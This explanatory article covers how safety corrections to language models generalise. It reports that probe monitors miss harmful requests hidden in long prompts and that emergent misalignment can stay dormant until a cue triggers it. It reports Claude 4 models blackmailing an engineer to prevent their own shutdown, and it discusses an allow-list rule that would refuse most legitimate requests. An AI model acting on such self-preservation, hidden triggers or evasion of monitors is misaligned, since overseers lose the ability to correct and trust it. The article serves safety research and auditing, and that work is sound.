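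Detecting the steering didn't help models resist it. Vectors that pushed toward a wrong answer to a factual question succeeded more often after the training than before on all five models tested, by 4 to 25 percentage points. One reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models produce garbled text, while the trained ones gave the wrong answer fluently. The training also lowered Gemma's score on grade-school math from 82.8 to 13.0 percent, although scaling the trained change back by a tenth recovered about 20 points and kept detection intact. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 percent of harmful requests after the training, up from 1 percent before.

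Users of a hosted model therefore gain little from asking it whether the company is steering it. They can't give the model this training, and a company that wanted to hide its steering wouldn't provide it. An auditor with enough access to retrain the model would learn more from reading the code that runs it.

The finding matters more for developers who use steering in their own safety tests. Anthropic, for example, suppressed Mythos 5's internal representations of being evaluated to see how the model behaves when it doesn't treat a situation as a test. If a model could detect the suppression, it might change its behavior in response, and the developer could mistake the result for its ordinary behavior.

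## What happens in contexts the designers did not foresee

A correction can behave differently in a setting its developer never tried, and a model that recognizes a safety test is one case of this problem. Researchers call a difference between the development data and later inputs a *distribution shift*. For a conditional correction, the main risk is that the gate will fail to detect its concept in an unfamiliar form. An always-on correction has no separate gate to fail, but in an unfamiliar setting it can lose its effect on behavior even though the changed weights remain.

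### Probes trained on short prompts

Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests had this problem with long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on short prompts and synthetic conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made the long prompts by placing a request before, after or between whole code repositories, so the request was a tiny part of the text. The table gives error rates in percent.

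| Gate | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Probe, learned weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Probe, highest average in a ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Probe, learned weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
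| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The simplest probe went from missing about one attack in seven to missing nearly all of them, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens swamped the few harmful ones. A probe that learned which tokens to weight more heavily did hardly any better, although it did very well on public datasets where the training and test data were alike.

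A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution. But a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. Suppose one harmless token in a million passes the threshold, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt then causes a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59 percent of the time. In Google's tests, a version that combined 20 such maximum scores raised false alarms on 82.1 percent of long harmless prompts.

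The ten-token windows are short enough that the rest of the prompt can't dilute them, but long enough to reduce a single odd token's influence on the score. Training on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

Both remedies fixed the problem with length but left others. The selected probe, which uses windows, still missed 26.3 percent of attacks that unfolded over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues also trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a validation set. Another of the 100 versions often did much better on the test data, but a developer can't identify it without examples from the new context.

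Inputs can also differ in subject or language from what a gate's developer expected. In Hu's comparison, several moderation models missed more harmful items outside their intended categories. Yoo and colleagues found that a limit set from English text falls in a very different place relative to a model's ordinary answers in Swahili. Anthropic translates and paraphrases the examples that train its classifiers, which helps with the languages and styles the company anticipated.

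A developer who has no labeled examples of a subject could use individual neurons of the model as detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

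### Allowing one subject instead of forbidding several

Most gates described so far activate on a forbidden subject, so an input that the gate doesn't recognize gets no correction. Lee and colleagues also tried the reverse with CAST, their method that checks each prompt once. They kept the condition vector for a subject such as health but flipped the threshold comparison, so the software added the refusal vector only to prompts it would previously have left alone. The resulting rule was "if the input is not about health, refuse".

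To build the conditions, the researchers took 1,300 everyday instructions and had a model rewrite each one to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health, which made six categories including the originals. For each condition vector, they contrasted 700 prompts from one category with 3,500 from the other five. They then tested the flipped rule on four categories they had not used to build the conditions: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware.

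The models refused these requests too. Nobody had to anticipate malware, because a request only had to look unlike the allowed subject to be refused. With a list of forbidden subjects, the model would have answered as usual unless the list included malware.

How well the flipped rule worked depended on the allowed subject. Lee and colleagues used a separate embedding model to measure how far each category's prompts lay from the others, and found that the rule raised refusals on other subjects more when the allowed category was more distinct. Allowing only hate speech worked better than allowing only legal opinions. This is awkward in practice, since a company is far more likely to want an assistant limited to legal questions than one limited to hate speech, and legal questions overlap with questions about finance, crime and privacy. The rewritten prompts also had a common origin, so real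 requests would probably vary more.

A list of allowed subjects changes what happens to inputs the gate fails to recognize, many of which are harmless, but it doesn't make the gate more accurate. Suppose a gate recognizes 95 percent of health questions and mistakes 2 percent of other requests for health questions. A rule that allows only health questions would then refuse 5 percent of them, probably including many in slang or a language the developer didn't test, and answer 2 percent of everything else. That may be acceptable in a health app, but a general assistant where 3 percent of requests concern health would refuse about 95 percent of all requests.

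The rule also does nothing about harmful requests within the allowed subject. Which dose of a drug is lethal is a health question, so a health assistant would still need a second gate that checks for harm.

### Safety training that didn't reach agents

Anthropic's Claude 4 models show how always-on training can become conditional without anyone intending it. Almost all of their harmlessness training used chats without tools. In later tests, the models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks in fictional companies, and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown.

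In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training. They argue that where the training didn't apply, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behavior therefore depended partly on the name, which should have been irrelevant.

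The researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the results with honeypots, which are staged scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behavior across three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned (%) |
|---|---|---|
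| None | 0 | 22 |
| Good behavior in similar honeypots | 30 million | 15 |
| The same kind of honeypots, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | About 3 |
| More of these | 85 million | About 1 |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1 |

Training the model on thousands of examples of resisting temptation had surprisingly little effect. The researchers then added instructions about ethics while Claude wrote the examples, so that the answers would include more reasoning, and deleted the instructions before training. The model in the examples still declined to misbehave but now explained why, and training on these examples was much more effective.

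The advice data differed more from the test than the honeypot data did, because a user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and the model only had to discuss it, without using tools. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much honeypot data. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Without the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how it should behave), the misalignment rate was 19 percent.

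On a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior, training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. Training on cases like the test can therefore remove a warning sign without fixing much of the problem.

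The researchers also trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. None of these documents were written to target blackmail, yet the blackmail rate in the test fell from 65 to 19 percent. In experiments with smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to existing chat exercises also helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the task.

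Documents can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models, each on documents discussing a different specification of how a model should behave, and then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values, so the examples alone hadn't determined how the models would extend them to new cases.

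These results don't show that Anthropic has solved the problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues noticed a related weakness in their own work, where models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The difference persisted in Opus 4.5. Their successes also came from trying many datasets, mostly on small and mid-sized models, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

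### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Training a model on a narrow task sometimes causes broad unwanted behavior outside that task. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether several of the remedies available to developers remove the problem or only confine it to certain contexts. They asked models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and counted the misaligned answers. Then they repeated the questions with cues that resembled the harmful training data. For most of the models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. For those whose training prompts had given an educational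 reason for the code, the cue said that the user was preparing materials for a class. For a model trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

| Remedy | Model | Misaligned without the cue (%) | Misaligned with the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20 percent poisonous fish recipes with 80 percent safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0 | 1.4 to 8.7 on three selected questions |
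| Mixing 20 percent insecure code with 80 percent harmless chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Training on 10,000 harmless chats after the insecure code | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.4 |
| Giving an educational reason for the insecure code in each training prompt | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1 |

All four models would have passed the ordinary test. Further training on harmless chats came closest to removing the misalignment, but it needed 10,000 examples and some misalignment remained. Mixing gave the most misleading results. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without the cue. Besides bad code, the cue led the models to give harmful advice and endorse extreme views on subjects unrelated to programming.

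A different remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes the prompts used in training. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behavior or makes it acceptable, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will link the behavior to the instruction and keep its general character. In effect, this turns an unwanted always-on change into a conditional one and relies on nothing triggering the behavior during use.

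Inoculation often works in ordinary use. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. The misalignment came from *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Anthropic has since begun using inoculation in Claude's training.

A conditional correction can activate when it should not. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When the researchers used that format to ask a model trained on these data for its name, it said Hitler 31 percent of the time. They then trained ten new models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared when the instruction was absent. When the researchers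 restored the instruction, those models gave Hitler's name nearly every time.

Other instructions could also bring the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so up to 90 percent of the time in some models and never in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" did so at substantial rates, perhaps because the models responded more to the shared words than to the meaning. A second inoculation instruction, about well-known people of the 20th century, suppressed the persona in every model, and only instructions very close to it brought the persona back. The wording of the inoculation therefore matters a lot, but nobody has a reliable way to choose it in advance.

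Anthropic's better results may be partly due to training the model on answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation instruction. When they later used the same instruction again, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6 percent of the open questions if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6 percent if it had trained on another model's. When the model had trained on its own answers, instructions similar or opposite to the original one no longer had any effect.

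The other feature is written reasoning. In a related test on DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4 percent after training on answers produced without reasoning and 3.1 percent after training on answers that included it. But deleting the reasoning from the second set raised the rate only to 6.3 percent, so the reasoning text accounts for a small part of the difference.

A developer can also reverse this idea by pairing an instruction that invites bad behavior with an example of good behavior. Kutasov and colleagues report that putting a "ruthless" instruction before well-behaved answers in training reduced misalignment further. Azarbal and colleagues call a similar method recontextualization. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt encourages bad behavior, so a stray cue should be less likely to trigger it.

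Dubiński and colleagues ran small fine-tuning experiments rather than the large-scale reinforcement learning that companies use, so their percentages don't predict how often a released model would misbehave. The remedies generally lowered misalignment even when the cue was present, so they are still worth using, provided the developer doesn't treat a clean score on ordinary questions as proof that the misalignment is gone.

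### Intended scope and learned scope

A correction's *learned scope*, the set of inputs on which it changes behavior, can be narrower or wider than the developer intended. Claude 4's safety training affected too few situations, while OpenAI's reward for one playful personality spread talk of goblins to its other personalities. RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations, made models fail ordinary questions that mentioned a virus. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide knowledge behind mechanisms resembling a backdoor.

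Training data can't rule out differences in behavior between the contexts it covers and those it doesn't. If every safety example is a chat, the rules "behave well" and "behave well in chats" fit the examples equally well. Which one the model learns depends on other things, such as its earlier training. A probe trained only on short harmful examples has the same problem. But a developer can run a probe on new inputs and read its score directly, whereas the learned scope of a change to the weights shows only in the model's behavior.

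Testing more ordinary requests is an inefficient way to find a gap in a correction's coverage, just as it is for finding a hidden correction that rarely fires. If a fixed set of questions never includes the cue for the bad behavior, the developer would miss the problem no matter how many answers they collected.

A better test changes one feature that shouldn't matter and keeps everything else the same. Depending on the correction, the feature could be the language, the length of the prompt, the AI's name or the presence of tools. Dubiński and colleagues' paired questions work this way. A strange prompt might upset any model, so they also ran their cues on models without the harmful training. The effect of a cue is then

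(M_cue − M_plain) − (B_cue − B_plain)

where M is the rate of bad answers from the corrected model and B is the rate from the comparison model. The same method can detect a scope that is too wide, if the developer measures wrong answers or needless refusals on harmless inputs that resemble the target.

Developers also need tests that played no part in designing the correction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents could optimize their methods on some benchmarks, but the researchers then tested them on a benchmark they had held back, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods remained effective in all three. This is more encouraging than the honeypot result, although it concerns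 the strongest methods found for problems that already had good public tests.

All these tests require someone to guess which feature matters, and few people would think to try "When roleplaying, be funny!". A developer who still has the training data can search it for unusual formats and phrases. An auditor with access to the weights can compare each neuron before and after the correction, as Shone and Dunlap did, and look at which text activates the ones that changed. This method helped auditors find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models, including backdoors and emergent misalignment. But researchers had deliberately given these test models the behaviors, so it is harder to know how many accidental conditions the method would miss.
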